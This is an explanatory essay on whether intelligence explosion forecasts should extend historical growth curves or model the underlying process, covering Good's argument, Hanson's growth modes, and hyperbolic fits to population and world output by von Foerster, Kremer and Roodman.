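# Should intelligence explosion forecasts extrapolate growth curves or model optimisation processes?

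## What is being forecast, and two ways to forecast it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems design better AI systems. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system does the next round of work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in terms of a workforce. AI systems that get better and faster at AI research in effect add researchers, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

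A weak form of this already exists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies report that their models speed up the companies' own research. The field has no agreed measure of how much of the research AI systems do. Forecasters want to know how fast AI would progress if AI systems did most or all of the research, and they can use two methods. Curve extrapolation fits a curve to past data over time and extends it. A process model starts from whatever produces the growth, including its inputs and returns, and derives the growth from that. The methods can give very different answers about an intelligence explosion because what produces the growth changes when AI systems take over AI research.

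### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

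The explosion does not follow from the steps up to "could design better machines", though those steps are hard to fault if one grants that such a machine can exist. The argument contains no unit of time, so a redesign might take an afternoon or a decade. "Better" might mean twice as good or one per cent better. The gains might also shrink. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more capable, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet capability always stays less than 22 per cent above the first machine's.

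The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the thesis and treats it as an open quantitative question, which seems right because logic alone doesn't settle it. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but nobody did. That counts against Good as a forecaster of dates but not against his argument, which included no timetable.

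### Shapes of growth

Speed, size and limits are all features of a growth curve, and a few kinds of curve cover most of what forecasters have proposed. In every column of the table, the quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
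| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. In the table, the first hyperbolic doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At year 2 the columns differ by only a few hundredths, so someone with noisy data from those two years couldn't tell which curve it followed.

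One equation produces all three columns:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows (capability, say), dA/dt is how fast it is growing, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly the present level of A feeds back into its own growth. The table has k = 0.1 throughout, with p = 0 for the linear column, 1 for the exponential and 2 for the hyperbolic. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before:

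- With p below 1, doublings take longer and longer. At p = 0.5 each takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Growth never stops, but it never explodes either.
- With p exactly 1, all doublings take the same time.
- With p above 1, doublings get shorter and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. At p = 2 that date is year 10; at p = 1.1, from the same start, it is year 100.

A decade of data barely distinguishes p = 1.1 from plain exponential growth. After ten years, the values are 2.87 and 2.72. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts from curves alone, because that slight difference in the exponent determines whether there is a singularity.

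Some economists have rejected any p other than 1. If p is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, which no real quantity can do. If p is below 1, knowledge must have started from zero at a past date. Only exponential growth, where p equals 1, avoids both problems. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, rejects this reasoning because a simplified model need not hold for all time. A hyperbola can describe growth accurately for a period and then fail. He reads the singularity as a date before which some other factor must take over. That factor could be an upper limit, as in logistic growth, where the growth rate falls towards zero as the quantity nears the limit. The resulting curve is S-shaped, but well below the limit it looks just like an exponential.

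The shape of the growth curve matters a good deal for what people mean by an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that a quantity growing 2 per cent a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years still needs twenty. Most writers on the subject have therefore had hyperbolic growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that such a strong assumption needs an equally strong argument, and that a past spell of fast growth does not supply one, since fast growth often slows down. The objection is fair, but it applies to any claim about p, including the claim that growth will stay exponential. The question is then how anyone could find out what p is.

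### A nuclear pile, forecast both ways

The two methods are easiest to compare when the mechanism is known, as it is for a nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Yudkowsky uses the story to introduce his question, but warns that he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds. The pile's behaviour depended on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. When this factor is above 1, the neutron count grows exponentially. Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and after each pull the count rose and then settled at a new level.

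Someone who had only the chart of neutron counts would have seen the count rise and level off several times, once after each pull of the rod, and would have forecast another plateau. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. The count doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, until the team shut the reaction down.

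It would also have been unsafe to extend the new curve. The multiplication factor was 1.0006, and about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. These late neutrons slowed the doubling time to two minutes. If the factor had reached 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The two-minute curve holds only while the rod doesn't move, and the chart doesn't show the rod's position.

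Fermi's model needed data too. The rule that a pile grows when the factor exceeds 1 can't be used to forecast anything without the factor's value for a particular pile, which depends on measured properties of uranium, graphite and cadmium. With such values, Fermi could calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve the algorithms of a mind. Without measured values, a process model can yield almost any forecast, depending on what its builder puts in. Recent work tries to fill this gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the conditions for an explosion, then uses data on recent AI progress to check whether they hold.

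Curves also depend on processes, but less visibly. Moore's law, in its popular form, is that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. The curve held for decades, even though the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to figures Thorstad takes from a review by economists. The industry kept to the curve by putting vastly more labour and capital into research. A forecaster who extends Moore's law is therefore also forecasting, usually without saying so, that labour and capital will keep growing enough to sustain it.

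### The outside view and the inside view

Writers on the intelligence explosion often describe their disagreement using two terms from psychology, the outside view and the inside view. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar past cases turned out, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who drew the distinction with Amos Tversky, illustrates it in *Beware the 'inside view'* with a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, the members privately estimated that a finished draft would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken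 seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years to finish.

Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of that outside forecast a fluke. He favours the outside view in general because, "if the reference class is properly chosen", it gives a ballpark figure that one can then adjust. The reference class is the set of past cases that count as similar. It is easy to choose for a textbook but hard to choose for machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky objects that everyone who takes the outside view of such machines seems to pick a different class and get a different answer.

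The outside view overlaps with curve extrapolation, and the inside view with process models, but they are not equivalent. In Kahneman's story, his team took the inside view and still got its estimate by extrapolating a crude curve. The members knew how long two chapters had taken them and projected that pace over the rest. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use the terms in several related senses, and that some have proposed dropping them. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) blames detailed plans and scenarios for over-optimistic forecasts. The psychological evidence is therefore a reason to distrust such plans and scenarios, but it does not show that a trend line forecasts better than a causal model.

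### Chip speed, compute and factories

"Faster computers" can mean several things, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion have often slid from one to another.

Chip speed is the number of steps a chip performs in sequence each second. If a researcher is a program, it can finish a chain of reasoning in half the time on a chip that runs twice as fast. Good expected the pulse rate of computers to exceed the brain's by a factor of perhaps a million, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with very many operations going on at once. The trend in sequential speed broke down in 2004, as Yudkowsky notes, while manufacturers kept fitting more transistors into a given area.

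Compute is the quantity of computation available. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the processing power, hardware and capacity that developers need to build and run AI systems. Twice the compute can mean twice as many program-researchers, each running at the same speed as before. Compute can grow even if chips don't improve, because companies can buy more of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplied together, these give the roughly fourfold yearly rise in the compute used for the largest training runs. Algorithms have also become about three times as efficient each year, which lets the same amount of compute do more. Forecasters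 often multiply this gain by the growth in compute and call the product "effective compute".

Self-improvement can also run through the physical technology that turns designs into chips and factories. An AI system might produce a better chip design in an hour, but somebody still has to make the chip. Genewein and colleagues expect manufacturing to dampen any self-improvement loop that depends on it, since nobody can speed it up at will. A loop that runs only through software avoids this delay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as one that could keep accelerating without growth in compute or the number of human researchers. Forecasts of explosions within days or weeks therefore depend either on software alone or on a new, much faster way of manufacturing.

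### The point in dispute

Economists met a version of this problem in the 1970s. They had observed the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted higher inflation to push unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a regularity measured under one policy need not hold under another, so a forecaster should model what stays fixed when the policy changes.

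AI research by AI systems would be a change of that sort. People did nearly all the research during the period covered by the existing series, so the level of AI had little effect on its own rate of growth. Once AI systems do the research, both k and p in the growth equation may take new values, and there are no past data from that condition. Genewein and colleagues say of recursive improvement that there is "no historic precedent to fit forecast-models". Defenders of extrapolation can answer that long trends have continued before when their causes changed, as Moore's law did through many generations of hardware. They can also object that quantities such as "research difficulty", which nobody can observe directly, give a modeller too much freedom. The economist Robin Hanson accordingly forecast the next jump in growth from the record of earlier jumps, while Yudkowsky held that no such record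 could stay valid once the minds doing the work had changed.

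## Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson then calculates how fast the economy would grow in a further mode if it resembled the earlier ones. AI hardly enters the calculation, which starts from estimates of world output since about two million BC and yields a doubling time for the whole economy.

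### Two million years of world product

World product is the market value of all goods and services that people produce. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson relied on a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population. De Long used a linear relation between a population's growth rate and its output per person, which seems to hold when people are poor. According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output over so long a span, while earlier writers had studied population.

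De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC were based on one source from 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer population estimates, one of about 10,000 people around two million BC and one of about half a million, which he entered at 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points, and its unit is one person living at subsistence.

Hanson fitted this series in two ways, the simpler of which was a sum of exponentials. This fit treats each mode as a separate economy with a fixed growth rate and adds them to get world product. A faster-growing economy that starts out tiny eventually overtakes a slower one. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. But one of the four, which doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious economic era. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum cannot make the change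 from farming to industry slow enough.

His second fit therefore combines the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and the power a controls how they combine. When a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. C's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is large, the bigger mode has nearly all the weight, so the economy switches abruptly when y overtakes x, but if a is close to zero, the weights shift slowly and the switch takes centuries. A large a means the modes are substitutes, as when hunters and farmers competed for the same land, while a small a means they help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

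With this formula three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7 per cent. The table gives the results, with the speed-ups written as plain ratios. (Hanson gives them as powers of two: 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2.)

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings during the mode | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 | unknown |
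| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The first row tracks the size of the largest animal brains in the fossil record rather than an economy. Hanson included it because brain growth seemed the relevant trend before humans existed, but he conceded that it isn't obviously growth in world product.

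The last row gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, a rate the world economy had never reached. The fitted curve approaches this rate, and Hanson's forecast starts from it. The paper was written in 2000 and has industry taking over in 2020, but the real world economy was doubling only about every 15 years. The averaging rule explains this. When farming and industry have equal weight and farming adds almost nothing, the economy grows at about half of industry's own rate and doubles every 12 or 13 years.

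### From three modes to a fourth

To make a forecast from the table, Hanson assumed that two quantities are drawn at each transition from probability distributions that do not change over time: how many times faster the new mode is, and how many doublings the old mode lasts. Past values can therefore be used to estimate the next ones.

The doubling time takes one division. Industry's 6.3 years are about 329 weeks.

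- If the next speed-up equals the one from hunting to farming, the new doubling time is 329 ÷ 246, or 1.3 weeks.
- If it equals the one from farming to industry, the result is 329 ÷ 144, or 2.3 weeks.
- If it equals the one from brain growth to hunting, the result is 329 ÷ 152, or about 2.2 weeks (Hanson's own figure is 2.1).

The economy would therefore double every 9 to 16 days, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

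The date of the next mode is much less certain. Industry had already gone through more doublings than hunting or farming did, so if it had lasted only as many as they did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, like brain growth, the date is 2072. Hanson also tried counting from 2020, when industry becomes dominant in his fit. From then, 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each give dates near 2067 and 2075, and 16 doublings give 2120.

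These figures all come from the CES fit. The sum of exponentials starts from a doubling time of 15 years and has four past speed-ups, two of them small because they involve the unexplained 58-year mode. If the next speed-up matches one of these, the next doubling time is about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The two fits have the same number of free parameters, and the total squared error of the CES fit is only 8.5 per cent smaller. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between a next doubling time of two weeks and one of four years. Hanson preferred the CES fit largely because he could interpret all its modes, which is a sensible reason but depends on a judgement about economic history that cannot be confirmed from the series itself.

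His forecast also changed between versions, with the predicted doubling time becoming shorter and the claim more cautious. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson forecast a doubling time "between one month and four years". The abstract he posted in March 2000, under the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, said that we "should expect" a doubling time measured in weeks. By December 2000, the abstract of Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, said that the record only "weakly" suggested one measured in days.

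Hanson suggested why new modes appear. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. The new mode could then exist for a long time inside the old economy before it was big enough to affect the total. He pointed to scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The industrial mode may therefore have begun with specialists who spread knowledge through their own networks. This is the beginning of a process model, but the forecast does not use it, so the ratios in the table would give the same answer if the industrial mode had some other cause.

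### The forecast in 2008

Hanson brought the argument to a wider audience in June 2008 with *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. He used "singularity" to mean any sudden jump to a much faster growth mode, not a formula reaching infinity. He wrote that each switch in the record had made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast, and that a similar switch would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month.

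The estimate of roughly a week to a month doesn't quite follow from these figures. If industry doubles every 15 years, a 60-fold speed-up gives a doubling time of three months, and a 250-fold speed-up gives about three weeks. The estimate requires starting from the earlier paper's 6.3 years, but the 60-fold speed-up assumes a doubling time of 15 years. Using 6.3 years throughout gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Any of these would be an enormous change, but the choice of starting figure affects the answer about as much as the choice of past transition.

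The same month, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) presented the forecast as an exercise in the outside view and added that the changeover would take "a few years at most". Each earlier changeover had taken much less time than the old economy needed to double. The change to farming took a few millennia, when the hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years. The change to industry took a few centuries, when the farming economy doubled every 900 years. The CES formula gives a similar result. With industry's value of *a*, a new mode that doubles every 6.3 years needs about 450 years to go from 1 per cent of the weight to half, and one that doubles every 2.3 weeks needs about three years. In the magazine's version, the economy doubles annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and within two more years it might grow a millionfold.

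Hanson was less sure of these claims than the article suggests. He complained on his blog that its opening was too bold. The printed text has him expecting a break "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, where his last draft had said only that one "may" follow and that it would be "just as dramatic". That November he began a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials just stopped, Hanson put the probability of the series "not continuing roughly as it has" at between 1/4 and 1/2. He also wrote that long-term trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so".

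The growth forecast also does not depend on which innovation starts the next mode, so someone could accept it and think AI irrelevant. Hanson needed a second argument, about labour, to connect the forecast with AI.

### Machine workers

In the magazine article, Hanson argues that an innovation confined to one small sector cannot multiply the growth of the entire economy, because improving one part of a large system brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole. He therefore rules out farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction, each of which makes up only a few per cent of a rich economy. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace most human labour would affect nearly everything.

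Hanson used a landscape metaphor to explain why machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing such a jump. The tasks that people do best are high ground, the tasks that machines do best are under water, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. A machine that takes over one task usually makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for instance, raised the wages of machinists and designers while lowering those of saddle makers. But if many human tasks lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise in the water lets machines take over all of them at once.

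Whole brain emulation would produce such a plateau. It would involve scanning a particular human brain in fine detail, modelling how each part of each neuron responds to signals, and running the model on a computer. The emulation could do whatever the original person could do, so it would come close to human ability on most tasks at once. The first might cost many billions of dollars, a copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. In the debate, Hanson guessed that emulation would take two to six decades, and he thought it more likely than directly programmed AI to succeed first.

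He gave three reasons why an economy of such workers would grow faster:

1. Factories can make workers much more quickly than people can raise and educate them. Hanson thought this alone "could easily double or quadruple growth rates".
2. Computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows. Once computers do the work, the cost of adding a worker falls at that faster pace.
3. A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on developing them, so computers should improve faster still.

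Hardware is therefore essential to this argument, mostly because of its price. Emulations could run faster than a brain on powerful enough chips, but the growth argument requires only that they be cheap and numerous. They also don't have to become cleverer. Hanson says his forecast doesn't depend on how fast machine intelligence increases. He describes an explosion of the workforce, without the step in Good's argument where each machine designs a better one.

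This second argument is a process model, and its numbers imply slower growth than the historical ratios do. Two to four times faster growth would cut a 15-year doubling time to between about four and seven and a half years. In the figures Hanson cited in 2000, computer hardware doubled every one to two years. His formal model of machine intelligence, drafted in 1998, indicated that the economy might double in "a year or so, or even much less". A 2001 version of that model has computing capacity improving by 40 per cent a year, or doubling about every two years. Getting from one year to two weeks takes another factor of 26, which only the third reason could supply, and the article gives no number for that feedback. The figure of weeks therefore still comes from the historical ratios. The economics of machine workers makes it less surprising that growth should speed up at all.

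Another essay by Hanson from June 1998 shows how much the forecast can depend on the assumed mechanism. According to the summary in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, the essay derives growth from the supply of and demand for investment capital. People's impatience limits investment in the familiar slow mode, while the world's total wealth is the limit in a fast mode. Based on historical trends, the essay estimates that the switch to the fast mode is roughly a century and a half away, well after the dates near 2070 in the growth-mode paper.

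### Doubling the physical economy

A forecast of world product is also a forecast of physical production. An economy that doubles every two weeks doubles 26 times in a year and grows about 67-million-fold. Some of that growth could be services that machine minds sell one another, but the minds would need chips and electricity, and therefore chip factories and power stations. In Hanson's account most tasks complement one another, so a slow stage of production would hold back the rest. A two-week doubling time therefore requires factories that can reproduce themselves in weeks, which Hanson assumes but does not describe. The scenario in his 2000 paper holds only if the new mode does not "hit limits to slow it down".

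Hanson did not expect manufacturing technology to start the next mode. He wrote in 2008 that even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which then made up less than 10 per cent of US output. He may be right about what starts a mode, but sustaining one could still require advances in manufacturing, because a sector that is small today becomes a bottleneck if everything around it grows a millionfold and it does not.

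World product counts goods at market prices, so somebody also has to buy what the machines make. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) raises this difficulty against Hanson's model, in which wages fall steeply. It finds a possible answer in the model, since humans who keep a constant share of capital could see their investment income rise quickly even as their wages collapse.

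### How much a few transitions can support

Hanson tested his curves by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES fit, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the full arrival of industry around 2060. But its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as the estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

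By 1900, however, industry was well under way, and the forecast needs a method that works across a transition. The numbers in the table allow a rough version of that test. Someone in 1700 who knew farming's doubling time of 909 years and the two earlier speed-ups could have divided by 152 or 246 to predict a next doubling time of 6.0 or 3.7 years. The CES value is 6.3 and the observed value about 15, so this would have been a good guess at a time when nobody had seen growth of that kind. The predicted date would have been much too late. If the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, they would have expected industry to dominate from around the year 3230.

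Recent growth also casts doubt on the figure of 6.3 years. If the CES fit is right, the world economy's doubling time should have fallen from about 19 years in 1950 to less than 14 in 2003, as industry's share of the economy grew. Hanson's 2008 article reports that growth over those years was relatively steady, with little evidence of a recent acceleration. Industry's doubling time may instead be near 15 years. The industrial revolution reached different countries at different times, which would lengthen the transition in the worldwide total and could make the CES fit predict more acceleration than there is.

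Hanson's forecast is less precise than the closeness of its three speed-ups (152, 246 and 144) suggests. Even if he is right that they come from one fixed distribution, three draws are too few to estimate its spread well. Assuming the logarithms of the speed-ups are normally distributed, a standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three days to about eight weeks. Excluding brain growth, which was never part of the economy, leaves only two speed-ups. The interval then runs from less than an hour to about twelve years, which is longer than the 6.3-year doubling time from which the forecast starts.

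The oldest figures are weak too. Hunting's doubling time depends mainly on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about 4 million when farming began. These imply between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. The estimate for 750,000 BC lies close to the same growth curve, which is mildly reassuring. But the geneticists whose work Hanson used claimed only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, and many other growth paths would also fit so few points. If the population stayed flat for a million years and then rose quickly, hunting was not one steady growth mode and its doubling time means very little.

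Yudkowsky mainly disputed which events belong in the list. Hanson's own list varied. The 1998 paper fits three economic modes and borrows a fourth from biology, the 2008 blog post counts four past transitions (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), and the magazine article considers a fifth era, in which the universe grew. Yudkowsky argued that to put brains, farming and self-improving AI under one heading is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He would have compared such an AI only with the first replicating molecule, and only in the size of the event. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He also asked why the transitions had happened, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work.

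Hanson answered that he had not collected the events arbitrarily, but had grouped them by sudden increases in growth, using concepts that economists had tested on many other cases. This justifies treating farming and industry as the same sort of event, because both changed the growth rate of the whole economy and almost nothing else in the record did. It doesn't explain why the next increase should be about as large as the last two, and the figure of weeks depends on that assumption. *A note on historical economic growth*, which is broadly sympathetic to Hanson, finds no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern and treats his extrapolation as a best guess if they do follow one.

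Hanson's conclusion could hold even if the next mode were much slower than he projects. If it doubled only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would still be over in forty years. This argument needs only the weaker claim that growth comes in separate steps and that at least one more is possible. Even the separate steps are open to dispute, though. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots De Long's data against the size of the economy instead of the date, and interprets the result as growth speeding up continuously as the economy gets bigger.

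## Hyperbolic fits to population and world output

If growth speeds up continuously as a quantity gets bigger, a hyperbola describes it better than a series of exponentials. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic fit to world population in *Science*. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

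### The doomsday equation

The engineers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because the exponent is so close to 1, N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and population doubles each time the years left halve. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to a p of about 2, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to population.

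Animal populations that compete for limited food grow more slowly as they become crowded, which produces an S-shaped curve. The engineers tried a hyperbolic curve for humans because people can communicate and cooperate against their environment, so a larger population might improve its own living conditions and grow faster. They offered this only as a hypothesis and used the data to estimate how strong the effect was.

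The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent. The engineers also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence then available. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

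The table compares the formula with population figures compiled by the economist Michael Kremer in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The 2024 figure is a United Nations estimate that HeadTopics reports.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
| 1950 | 2,432 | 2,516 |
| 1970 | 3,277 | 3,693 |
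| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 |
| 2024 | 63,000 | 8,200 |

For thirty years after publication, the real population was slightly ahead of the curve. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that population fell behind the curve around 1993, but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994.

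By then the process had been failing for 25 years. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Over the 1980s, the formula implied average growth of 2.4 per cent a year, but actual growth averaged 1.8 per cent. The forecast still looked accurate when judged only by population totals, because those totals reflected decades of faster growth.

The engineers correctly expected technology to keep people fed. They also proposed a control mechanism to cut the average family to just above two children, but did not foresee that people would choose smaller families as they got richer. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) cites a United Nations projection that population will peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

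### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer supplied the economic model that the engineers lacked. It has two parts:

- **Ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.
- **Food.** Land is fixed. When better technology lifts income above a subsistence level, population grows until income falls back to that level. Technology therefore makes the population larger but not richer. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

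Together, these two parts make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the case p = 2. Kremer therefore derives the hyperbola rather than assuming it.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Extrapolating from the 1960 population with his coefficient gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to the engineers' date. The agreement adds little evidence, since both estimates used much the same historical data.

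His other test did not depend on the world series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions, which began with the most people, should have advanced furthest by 1500. The Old World then had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania had even simpler tools than mainland Australia, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The four inhabited regions ranked in the predicted technological order, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance.

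This is better evidence for the mechanism than another good fit would be, though it comes from a few regions that also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model predicts the regions' ranking by population density better than it predicts the densities themselves. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to make the feedback about six times as strong as in his regression, and the model still predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas.

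The model can also explain why the acceleration ended. Population growth has an upper limit, but the growth rate of technology keeps rising with the number of people, so technology eventually grows faster than population and income per person rises. Kremer assumed, in line with studies of fertility, that population growth increases with income among poor people and decreases among richer ones. Once people are rich enough, better technology therefore no longer speeds up population growth. He published this about 25 years after growth had peaked, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast, but the engineers' formula could not have produced a slowdown at any date.

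### Roodman's random histories

Output growth has not slowed as much as population growth, so a hyperbola might still describe the economy. In 2020 David Roodman tested this for Open Philanthropy, using world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion (4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion. His estimate of p was about 1.55, lower than for population but still well above 1.

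A plain hyperbola describes only one possible history. Roodman added random shocks with lasting effects, so that a plague which shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He then simulated thousands of histories from the same starting point. In one of them the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. When the simulations started in 10,000 BC, the median date of infinite output was 1527. When they started in 2019, it was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

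Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output avoidable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from 2019, the calculated probability that output never explodes was 1 in 10^69. This calculation assumes that one equation has governed growth since the Stone Age and will continue to. The chance that this assumption is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69, so the figure is not the probability that the real economy will avoid an explosion.

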